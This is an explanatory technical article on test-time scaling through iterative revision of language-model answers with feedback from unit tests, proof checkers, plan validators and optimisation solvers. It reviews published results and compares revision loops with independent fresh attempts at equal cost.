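# Iterative revision with solver and validator feedback as test-time scaling for language models

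## How the loop of generating, checking and revising works

Iterative revision is a method for improving a language model's answers without training the model further. (A language model is a program trained to predict how a text continues.) The model generates an answer and a separate program checks it. If the check fails, the model generates another answer with the checker's report added to its instructions. Most work on the method concerns programming, formal mathematical proof and planning, where a program can check an answer with little computation even when finding one is hard.

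Suppose a model has to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Its first version sorts the list and takes the second-to-last item.

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

Suppose a model is asked for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, and its first attempt sorts the list and returns the second-largest item. On [4, 9, 7] the function correctly returns 7, but on [5, 5, 3] it returns 5 instead of 3. The test program prints the failing input, the value returned and the value expected. A short script adds the failed code and that printed line below the original task and sends everything back to the model. The model's revised code removes duplicates before sorting.

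```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Both tests pass and the loop stops. The test program is the *validator*, an outside program that decides whether an answer is acceptable. The line about [5, 5, 3] is its *diagnostic*, which is whatever the validator returns beyond accept or reject. The second call to the model is a *revision round*, an attempt whose prompt (the text the model receives) contains material from earlier failures. In other fields the validator may be a proof checker, a plan checker or a *solver*, which searches for a solution to formally stated constraints or proves that none exists. An answer can pass the validator and still be wrong. The repaired function still crashes on [5, 5], and neither test would catch that.

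The general procedure is short.

```
input: task x, model M, validator V, budget B

prompt = x
while some of B remains:
    y = one output of M for this prompt
    accepted, diagnostic = V(x, y)
    if accepted:
        return y
    prompt = x + failed attempts + their diagnostics
return a fallback answer, or report failure
```

The budget may limit rounds, money, time or *tokens*, the words and word fragments in which models read and write. Published versions differ mostly in how they build the new prompt. Some keep every earlier attempt, while others keep only the latest. Some paste in the raw error message, while others have the model explain the error in writing first. In the basic version the model is *frozen*, so its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout.

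### Samples and test-time scaling

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, then a decoding program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. A *sample* is one complete output. When the program picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, two samples from the same prompt soon diverge, because every later probability depends on the tokens already chosen. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives essentially the same output every time.

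This randomness makes it worthwhile to ask again. *Test-time scaling* is the general name for spending more computation when a model answers a question, with its weights left alone, in order to get a better answer. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define it through a curve:

G(B) = E[U(x, A(x, B))]

Here x is a task, A(x, B) is the answer that a given procedure returns within budget B, U scores that answer (often 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and E averages over tasks and over the procedure's random draws. The curve does not have to rise as B grows, and some of the procedures below do worse with a larger budget.

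*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling from test-time learning, in which the system changes its own state and keeps the change for later tasks. The basic revision loop is a form of scaling because its diagnostics stay in the prompt and disappear when the task ends. A model that corrects its handling of duplicates after a failed test may therefore make the same mistake on the next task.

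### Fresh attempts and revision rounds

If the first answer fails and some budget remains, the system can either run a revision round or make a *fresh attempt*, which is an independent sample from the original prompt, generated without seeing earlier failures. *Trust but Verify!* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of checking methods, calls revision sequential scaling and fresh attempts parallel scaling. Many systems combine the two by starting several separate attempts and revising each one. The number of attempts is the system's *breadth*, and the number of revision rounds for each attempt is its *depth*.

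In a fresh attempt at the function above, the model would have to think of duplicates by luck, whereas a revision round has the list [5, 5, 3] in its prompt. However, fresh attempts can all run at once, while each revision round must wait for the previous one. A fresh attempt also doesn't carry over mistakes from a bad start. Hariri and colleagues point out that a system that keeps a single evolving answer has no alternative to switch to, so it can recover from an early misconception only by revising that answer.

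Comparing a revision loop with a single answer does not show whether revising works better than making independent attempts. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will be correct 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of the time, and a reliable validator will pick it out. A loop that reaches 60% on that task after three attempts has doubled the single-answer score but done worse than three independent attempts. Revision is worthwhile only if, after a failed attempt, an attempt that has seen the failure is more likely to succeed than an independent one, and by enough to justify its longer prompt and extra text. Testing this requires an *equal-cost comparison*, in which revision and independent attempts get the same budget of tokens, money or time.

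The validator's verdict helps revision and fresh attempts equally, because either way the system can stop at the first attempt that passes. Only revision uses the failed attempt and the diagnostic, so any advantage it has over fresh attempts must come from those.

### Outside validation and self-criticism

Many published loops have no validator. The model reviews its own answer, and the next prompt includes that review instead of a validator's diagnostic. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) named this *intrinsic self-correction*, meaning that the model tries to fix its answer without outside feedback.

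Loops that use a validator and loops that use self-review differ in what enters the prompt. A validator adds a fact the model did not have, in this case that the code returned 5 when run on [5, 5, 3]. A self-review comes from the same weights that produced the mistake. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that steer models with written feedback, calls this problem *circularity*. According to the survey, self-correction degrades when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and a model cannot supply knowledge it lacks by reflecting. A separate model trained to score answers is an intermediate case. It may not share the writer's blind spots, but Hariri and colleagues still class its scores as proxies, whose value depends on the judge's training and on how people use it.

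### The origins of the loop in 2023

The loop took its present form in several papers from the spring of 2023, which differed on where the criticism should come from. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model to write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it for up to four rounds, keeping all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. The method gained about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, mostly on tasks where quality is a matter of taste. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and the original replies 25.4%. In mathematics the gain was 0.2 points or less, which Madaan and colleagues attributed to poor criticism, since ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems. The gain rose above five points when an outside source flagged the wrong answers. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023)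 split the work among an actor, an evaluator and a component that writes a short lesson from each failure, and kept the last one to three lessons in memory. The evaluator varied by task. For programming the model wrote its own tests, and for question answering the system compared each attempt with the correct answer.

Two other papers used outside programs. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran the model's code against unit tests (small checks that pair an input with its expected output) and gave it the results, as in the loop described at the start of this section. They allowed ten turns, but most successful repairs took three or fewer. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave the model a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematical ones, and had it base its critiques on the results.

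### Revision with no outside check

Several early successes with self-correction used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the system never changed an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues tested models with and without this help. With it, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without it, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its first answer, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

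Huang and colleagues found a second flaw in the prompts, which gave the requirements for one Self-Refine task in the feedback prompt instead of the first prompt. The task was to write a sentence that includes a long list of given words, and Madaan and colleagues had reported a rise from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirements into the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

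Their models are now old, and they matched compute for only one related method, a debate among copies of a model. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) matched it throughout. It tested seven methods on open models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Mirzaei counted every token a method generated, including critiques, and compared its accuracy with that of repeated sampling at the same token count. Repeated sampling meant asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling. Ten were reliably worse, and two of those remained so after a stricter correction for running 36 tests. All ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. On MATH-500, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine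 and 73.0% with repeated sampling at the same token count.

In five of the six settings in the results table, Self-Refine ended with the same accuracy as a single answer at temperature zero but used roughly five to six times as many tokens. In those settings, the model either left its answers unchanged or made as many correct answers wrong as it corrected.

Part of the explanation is that models approve their own answers. Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, and the smallest model never did so on its 300 questions, so the loop never ran. *ATLAS* (2026) reports the same behavior in separate experiments with Self-Refine, whose feedback step accepted the first draft on most questions. When Mirzaei forced Reflexion to run three rounds regardless, it scored below the sampling baseline in every setting, by 10.1 points for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

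With 150 questions per benchmark, the study can only detect differences of about five or six points or more, so it could have missed a small benefit. The models are also tiny by the standards of late 2026. A majority vote only makes sense where answers can be compared for equality, which favours sampling in mathematics and rules it out for essays. Still, most earlier claims that loops succeed without an outside check had skipped this comparison.

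Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covers more models, 29 of them, and explains why the results vary so much. One round of unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on a causal reasoning test. If a is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then

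change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

In two of Zhang's settings, the model repaired 35% of its wrong answers. Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers but lost 1.1 points, because about 89% of its first answers were right and few were left to repair. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K spoiled 19.1% but gained 25.5 points, because it had started at 17.4%. That starting score is suspiciously low, since Mirzaei's 1.5-billion-parameter model got 70% on questions from the same benchmark with a single sample. The second pass may well have made up for a poor prompt or badly formatted answers more than it corrected faulty reasoning, much as Huang and colleagues had warned.

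The best case for self-correction comes from tasks where checking is far easier than solving. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and spoiled right answers in at most 2.1% of cases. Across a set of reasoning tasks, revision tended to help more when answers were easier to check. However, the study compared revision only with the first answer and left repeated sampling for later work. There is also little reason to go without a validator on SAT, since a few lines of ordinary code can check a solution without error.

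### What running the tests adds

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a critical survey, found no successful self-correction in general tasks when the feedback came from a prompted model alone, but found that self-correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available. A later survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reported that almost all the new systems it covered based their criticism on an external signal such as program execution or a solver.

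Chen and colleagues measured the difference early on by running their debugging loop with and without test execution. They used TransCoder, which involves translating C++ to Python, and MBPP, which involves writing short Python programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with the best feedback format in each case.

| Model | Benchmark | Starting program | Revised, tests not run | Revised, tests run |
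|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Codex | MBPP | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | MBPP | 67.6 | 69.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | MBPP | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

Running the tests accounts for most of the gain on TransCoder and about half or more of it on MBPP. The results of Gou and colleagues are more mixed. On questions that require combining several facts, ChatGPT's score for word overlap with the right answer rose from 42.8 to 52.9 with the search engine and to 46.1 without it. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the code interpreter and to 77.0% without it.

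Even the TransCoder results don't show whether revising a program works better than generating a new one. The loop could retry for up to ten turns against the same ten tests that graded the final program, while the starting program had only one attempt. Some of GPT-4's 13-point gain would probably have come from any further attempt, even without the error message in the prompt.

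## What solvers and validators report, and how much of it helps

The diagnostic that a validator returns depends on what it checks.

| Validator | What the model submits | What comes back after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program | The failing input, the expected output and the actual output |
| Proof checker | A proof in a formal language | The position of the faulty step and the goal that remains |
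| Plan validator | A sequence of actions | The first action that cannot run and the condition it lacks |
| Constraint checker | Values for a set of variables | The constraints that those values break |
| Optimisation solver | A formal statement of the problem | A status such as infeasible or unbounded, or a set of constraints that conflict |

The loop that repaired the `second_largest` function used unit tests. A proof checker such as Lean instead goes through a formal proof step by step. When a step fails, Lean reports its position, the assumptions available there, and the remaining *goal*, which is the statement still to be proved. For example, if a proof about all whole numbers covers only zero, the message contains the statement for the other numbers.

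VAL, a plan validator, checks a plan one action at a time. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which change the situation. In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise, a hand moves blocks between stacks and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. If the seventh step of a plan picks up a red block that has another block on it, VAL reports step 7 and the unmet precondition, that the red block must be clear. If every action can run but the blocks end up in the wrong arrangement, VAL reports the unmet goal.

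Graph colouring is a typical task for a constraint checker. The model has to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that linked points have different colours. The checker returns every link whose two ends have the same colour.

A language model usually calls an optimisation solver before it has an answer to check. The model translates a problem from ordinary language into variables, constraints and an objective (the quantity to maximise or minimise), and the solver searches for values for the variables. *Infeasible* means no values satisfy all the constraints at once. *Unbounded* means the objective can improve without limit, often because the model left out a constraint. Neither status shows which line of the formulation is wrong.

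### Minimal sets of conflicting constraints

Suppose a workshop has 4 machine hours to divide between two products. The first needs at least 3 hours and the second at least 1. A language model uses x and y for the hours given to each product, but misreads the 1 as a 2 and adds an unnecessary upper limit on x.

```
c1: x + y <= 4
c2: x >= 3
c3: y >= 2
c4: x <= 10
```

The solver returns "infeasible" because c2 and c3 together require at least 5 hours and c1 allows only 4. Dropping any one of these three constraints removes the conflict. Without c1, x = 3 and y = 2 works; without c2, x = 2 and y = 2 works; and without c3, x = 3 and y = 1 works. Dropping c4 leaves the problem infeasible.

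The constraints c1, c2 and c3 form an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*, which *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines as a set of constraints that has no solution although every proper subset has one. In logic, the usual name is *minimal unsatisfiable core*. A program can contain several such sets, possibly of different sizes. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Chinneck and Dravnieks. The commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX can compute such a set.

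The simplest way to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints, *deletion filtering*, removes each constraint in turn and runs the solver on the rest. The constraint stays out if the rest still has no solution and goes back in if the rest becomes solvable. Here c1, c2 and c3 go back in and c4 stays out. The method needs one solver call per constraint, which for small programs takes far less compute than a call to the model.

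A script can then build the next prompt from the result.

```
[the original task and the failed program]

This program has no solution. These constraints cannot all hold:
  c1: x + y <= 4
  c2: x >= 3
  c3: y >= 2
Any two of them can hold together.
Compare each one with the task. If one misstates the task, correct it.
If all three match the task, change nothing: the task has no solution.
```

The last line is there because a model that receives only the word "infeasible" cannot tell whether it made a mistake or the task is impossible, and it may keep changing the constraints until the solver finds a solution. If the second product really needed 2 hours, the right answer would be that no division exists.

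Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, measured how often this happens on 77 problems of seven types, including rosters, seating plans and timetables. Fourteen of the problems were impossible. Two models translated the problems into Answer Set Programming, a language that states such problems as rules, and had up to three revision rounds. One version of the loop returned the solver's raw message, and the other returned a minimal conflicting set with a prompt much like the one above. The weaker model ended up with a "solution" to 79% of the impossible problems with the raw message and 7% with the conflicting set. In both cases, the solver correctly solved whatever constraints the model had left in place.

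In one roster problem, the seven constraints in the set were the staffing requirement for the last day and a shift limit for each of six workers. The model had made the staffing requirement stricter than the text specified, and it corrected this in one round.

The extra detail made little difference for the stronger model, which solved 65 of the 77 problems with no revision, 68 with the raw message and 69 with the conflicting set. It solved 76 by reasoning step by step without a solver. Most of the loop's failures were in duty scheduling, where the model had to count workers across shifts and never got the formal version right on the first attempt. A conflicting set can help only when the model's constraints contradict one another. If they are consistent but misstate the task, the solver returns an answer to the wrong problem without reporting a conflict.

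Some systems do not distinguish a mistaken program from an impossible task. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool that writes optimisation programs for businesses, treats every infeasible or unbounded result as an error for the model to fix. When the business problem itself has no solution, the loop keeps revising until it reaches its limit, then returns a generic failure message. *ORPilot* suggests adding a classifier to separate the two cases before any revision starts, and explaining the set of conflicting constraints to the user in plain language. *OptiChat* (2025) uses such sets to explain infeasible programs to people, and *OptiRepair* (2026) trains a model to use them to repair supply-chain programs.

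Solvers can also measure the size of a conflict by adding a nonnegative *slack variable* s to a constraint and minimizing s. With c1 changed to x + y ≤ 4 + s, the smallest workable s is 1, so the workshop is one hour short. A model or a manager can act on that number more easily than on a status of "infeasible" alone.

### The LLM-Modulo design

Many tasks have several kinds of constraint, and no single validator covers them all. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed LLM-Modulo, a general design for such tasks. The language model proposes a complete plan, and a bank of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether the plan stays within budget or whether VAL accepts it. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. If a critic needs the plan in a special format, a language model can convert it.

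A controller combines the critics' reports into one prompt for the next round. It can report only that the plan was rejected, or include one error or every error. It can also request a different type of plan if the model seems stuck. The system returns a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

The design guarantees that any answer it returns is correct if every hard critic is a *sound validator*, one that never accepts a wrong answer, and if the critics together cover everything that matters. This holds however unreliable the model is, because the critics reject its mistakes. But the loop may never find an answer, since the model must first propose a correct one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and if the model never proposes the right kind of plan, no number of rounds will help.

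Kambhampati and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which a model received up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. Its success rate reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about moving packages, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and objects. Any Mystery Blocksworld plan that VAL accepted was still correct.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks for itineraries with flights, meals and accommodation within a budget. After up to ten rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, 1.6% with only the critics for the user's explicit requirements, and 1.1% with only the critic that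 checks the output format.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a later and larger study, added three sets of scheduling tasks with 1,000 to 1,600 problems each. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by a single answer and by a loop of up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
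| Trips through several cities | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meetings across a city | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar appointments | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

In one example, the request was for three days in Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. GPT-4o-mini chose a room with a minimum stay longer than the trip and a breakfast that did not appear in the data. The combined prompt that followed contained the original request, the whole failed itinerary and a numbered list of those two problems.

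These gains are real, but it is hard to tell what caused them, because the loop had up to ten attempts and the comparison had one. Some starting scores also look odd. GPT-4o began at 3.4% on the multi-city trips, below its smaller version, which suggests that a simple fault such as the output format explains part of its jump to 40%. The critics were the benchmarks' own grading programs, and a real travel agency would have to write its own. However, Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write most of the TravelPlanner critics with only small corrections.

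### How much the content of feedback mattered for GPT-4

*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), from the same Arizona State University group, was the fairest early test of these loops. It gave GPT-4 100 small graph-colouring problems, and the model solved 16% of them with a single answer. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a sound validator, it solved nearly 40%. The success rate was similar whether the validator only rejected the answer, identified the first link whose ends had the same colour, or listed all such links. Fifteen fresh attempts, with the same validator picking out any correct one, also solved 40%.

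In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the graph colouring experiment to Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld and the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They used 100 problems in each of the four domains. In the revision loops, each prompt contained every earlier attempt and the feedback on it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

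| Setup | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Validator, accept or reject only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Validator, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Validator, all errors | n/a | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh attempts with validator | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh attempts with validator | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
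| Most common of 15 answers, no validator | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound validator, and that the content of the feedback mattered much less than earlier work had claimed. Results in three of the four domains support this. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts did about as well as any form of feedback. In the Game of 24, the feedback loop scored eight to ten points higher, but with 100 problems a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and 25 fresh attempts did better than the loop. Each fresh attempt also uses fewer tokens, because its prompt does not grow with every failure.

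Blocksworld is an exception. With feedback on the first error, the model solved 87% of the 100 problems, compared with 68% for 15 fresh attempts and 72% for 25. The 19-point gain over 15 attempts is too large to put down to chance. The model solved 60% when it saw its failed plan and was told only that the plan was wrong, so the gain came from learning which step failed and why.

A plausible reason for the difference, which the experiment did not test, is that some wrong answers are easier to repair from feedback than others. When VAL reports a failure at step 7, the first six steps can run, and the model may be able to keep them and change the rest. In graph colouring, changing one point to mend a link can spoil the links to its other neighbours. Feedback is even less useful in the Game of 24, since knowing that an expression equals 15 gives little indication of how to reach 24. In one example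 with the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6, three attempts in a row came to 15, 18 and 17, although the validator reported each result and 6 × 4 × 1 × 1 is a solution. Mystery Blocksworld used the same validator and form of report as Blocksworld but showed no gain, so precise feedback also needs a model that can act on it.

#### When the model checked itself

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, the loop did worse than a single answer in three of the four domains. The exception was Blocksworld, where the loop scored 55% against 40% for a single answer. In all four domains, it did worse than every loop with a sound validator. The main cause was that GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test on answers whose correctness was known, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings (95.8%), 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans (97.1%), 20.7% of correct Game of 24 expressions and 15.5% of correct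 Blocksworld plans.

When a loop rejects a correct answer, the model has to try again, and its next answer is usually wrong. In the 2023 graph-colouring study, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring for 40 of the 100 problems at some point in the loop, but as checker it recognised none of them as correct. Its usual error was to report a link between two points of the same colour where the graph had none. Only one problem ended with a correct answer, because that colouring happened to come in the last round.

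Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step while checking helped on some tasks. In the Game of 24, its checking accuracy rose from 87% to 99%, and the self-checking loop solved 32% of problems, up from 3%, compared with 38% when using a sound validator. This checking produced 17 times as much output text. In graph colouring, the loop still solved no problems.

Today's systems check simple arithmetic and network links far more reliably than GPT-4 did, so the false-rejection rates are mostly of historical interest. The comparison with fresh attempts remains more relevant, though many later studies omit it.

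### Later measurements of feedback detail

Newer studies have varied the amount of feedback while holding the rest of the loop fixed. In the larger LLM-Modulo study, Gundawar and colleagues did this for calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini. Scores were consistently lower with a bare rejection than with a full list of conflicts, but reporting only the first conflict worked about as well as reporting them all. This agrees with the Blocksworld result, where reporting all errors worked no better than reporting only the first. One error may be enough because a model can often handle only one at a time, or because later errors follow from the first.

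*GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark in which models generate graphs that must satisfy stated constraints, compared four levels of feedback using GPT-4o-mini and three rounds. The quality score was 0.749 for retrying without a validator, 0.795 with accept-or-reject feedback, 0.802 when the feedback also included the category of the failed constraint, and 0.810 when it included each failed constraint with the expected and observed values. Accept-or-reject feedback therefore accounted for three quarters of the gain. Fresh attempts can use that feedback too, so only the last 0.015 is due to the added detail.

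How much a bare rejection helps also depends on the model. *Seq@K* (2026) compared five attempts with accept-or-reject feedback between them to five fresh attempts. On two programming benchmarks, the feedback raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 17 to 26 points but changed the scores of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. *Seq@K* attributes the difference to Sonnet's ability to work out for itself why its code failed. On another benchmark, which grades answers against a list of criteria, the same feedback raised scores by only one point on average across six models. Written critiques helped on that benchmark only when the critic could see the grading criteria, and revisions based on those critiques fixed many more faults than fresh attempts did.

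Together, these results suggest that a diagnostic helps most when it contains something the model could not have worked out from its own failed attempt. A strong programmer, human or machine, can often find a bug after learning only that one exists, but no one can infer a hidden grading criterion from learning only that an attempt failed.

A loop can also use a diagnostic without asking the model to interpret it. In the TravelPlanner tests, Gundawar and colleagues had the script remove from later prompts any accommodation that a critic had ruled out. With this change, GPT-4o's success rate after ten rounds rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose by less than half a percentage point. This looks like one of the least compute-intensive improvements, since it shortens the prompt and prevents the same mistake from recurring.

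They also asked GPT-4o-mini for several solutions in each round of calendar scheduling and continued the loop from every one. After ten rounds this solved 87.4% of the problems, against 61.6% for the ordinary loop. The wider search generated many more answers, however, so the result doesn't show that it would beat the ordinary loop on the same budget.

### Reasoning models in the loop

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, can solve far more problems on the first attempt than earlier models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model of this type. It solved 97.8% of the standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems with a single answer, compared with about 35% for GPT-4, which leaves almost nothing for a revision loop to correct on that set. However, o1-preview solved 52.8% of Mystery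 Blocksworld problems and only 23.6% of a set of 110 longer Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues report that putting o1 models in a loop with a sound validator improved their results further and guaranteed that accepted plans were correct. They also argue that an ordinary model in such a loop can sometimes match o1 at a much lower cost. Both points are based on models that are now two years old. In general, as generators improve, the loop's usefulness shifts towards harder problems, where single answers still fail.

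In the same study, Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. VAL would reject each of those plans, but it checks one plan at a time and cannot prove that no valid plan exists, so a loop with VAL would continue until its budget ran out. A solver that can prove infeasibility would do so in one call.

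Fully formal problems are often better solved without a language model. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 Blocksworld problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, and base their case for LLM-Modulo on problems that no conventional planner can express, where different critics each check part of the requirements.

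### Solvers inside longer searches

Some newer systems use solver feedback to guide a search over many versions of a program. *SolverLLM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for optimisation problems stated in ordinary language. It builds each formal version of a problem in six parts: problem type, sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints. The partial versions form a tree, with alternatives for each part as branches. Once a version is complete, the system turns it into code and runs a solver on it.

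The result of that run affects the search in two ways. First, it produces a score, which rises if the solver finds a feasible solution and falls if the code crashes. A language model's judgement of the solution also counts towards it. To choose where to continue, the system starts at the root and repeatedly picks the branch s′ of the current point s with the highest value of

Q(s′) + c √(2 ln N(s) / N(s′))

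Here Q is the average score of a branch so far, N is the number of visits to each point, and c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried branches. Second, a language model uses the result to comment on each of the six parts, and the system adds this advice to later prompts for the same part. The search can also reopen an earlier part if the comments identify it as faulty. Unlike a plain revision loop, SolverLLM can return to an older version and branch from there.

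Li and colleagues tested whether written feedback helps by turning it off. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points across the six benchmarks, and on IndustryOR, the hardest, it fell from 56% to 46%. Removing feedback made the search at most 11% faster, so extra time explains little of the gain. This is better evidence that the content of feedback helps than a comparison with a single answer. However, the feedback was the model's interpretation of the solver's result, and turning it off also stopped the search from reopening earlier parts.

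The gains from more search soon shrank. On the harder part of the Mamo benchmark, SolverLLM solved 69% of the problems after 10 iterations with about 32,800 tokens, and 76% after 20 with about 40,900. Another 30 iterations raised the total to 66,300 tokens but added only two percentage points.

In other work, the model writes a solver, a program meant to handle many instances of a problem such as vehicle routing. The validator runs the program on several instances and reports on each. A change that fixes the program on one instance can break it on another. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this *feasibility oscillation*. In one of its examples, a program gave valid solutions for all five instances, but for none of them after the next large rewrite.

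In one analysis of 69,890 failure records from five methods, 95.6% showed the same error pattern as another instance in the same round. A prompt that includes all of these records is long and makes the separate faults hard to see.

Their system, DiSH, handles both problems outside the model. It groups failures by type and puts one representative of each group in the prompt, along with the instances that already pass. It also limits how much the model may change. When few instances pass, the model may replace the whole algorithm. As more pass, the instructions restrict it to local changes. Once all pass, it may adjust only numerical settings, and only where that brings a clear benefit.

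Cao and colleagues measured each control separately on nine problems with four models. Their score combines how many instances a program solves with the quality of its solutions.

| Version | Score (%) | Tokens until the loop converged |
|---|---|---|
| Full feedback, no limits | 67.4 | 19,897 |
| Grouped feedback only | 69.0 | 16,335 |
| Limits on changes only | 76.4 | 14,804 |
| Both, best variant | 80.3 | 10,271 |

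The limits on changes account for most of the improvement, but careful selection of the feedback also helped. In a further test without adaptive limits, grouped feedback beat full feedback by 5.1 to 6.5%, while a random selection of the same size made almost no difference. The shorter prompt alone therefore does not explain the gain.

Cao and colleagues show that two loops with the same model and validator can differ by 13 points because of what the script does with the validator's output. They compared only methods that revise or recombine earlier programs, so the study does not show how DiSH would fare against independent programs written from scratch at the same cost.

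## How to compare revision with fresh attempts at equal cost

Comparing two ways of continuing after a failure takes two numbers for each: the probability that the next attempt succeeds and what it costs. Let p be the probability that one fresh attempt solves a given problem. Fresh attempts do not influence one another, so k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

P(at least one of k fresh attempts succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

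The average of this probability over all the problems in a benchmark is *pass@k*.

In a revision chain the chance of success can change from round to round. Let q1 be the probability that the first revision succeeds after the first attempt has failed, q2 the probability that the second revision succeeds after both earlier attempts have failed, and so on. These are *conditional success rates*. A chain fails only if every attempt in it fails, so

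P(the chain succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q1)(1 − q2)...

If every q equals p, the two formulas give the same result, and the failed attempts and diagnostics in the prompt have added nothing.

### The break-even rule

Each attempt multiplies the probability that everything has failed so far by 1 − s, where s is the attempt's own chance of success. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. Each attempt adds −ln(1 − s) to a running total, and the higher the total, the smaller the chance that every attempt fails. On a fixed budget, the better next step is therefore the one with the larger value of

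−ln(1 − s) / c

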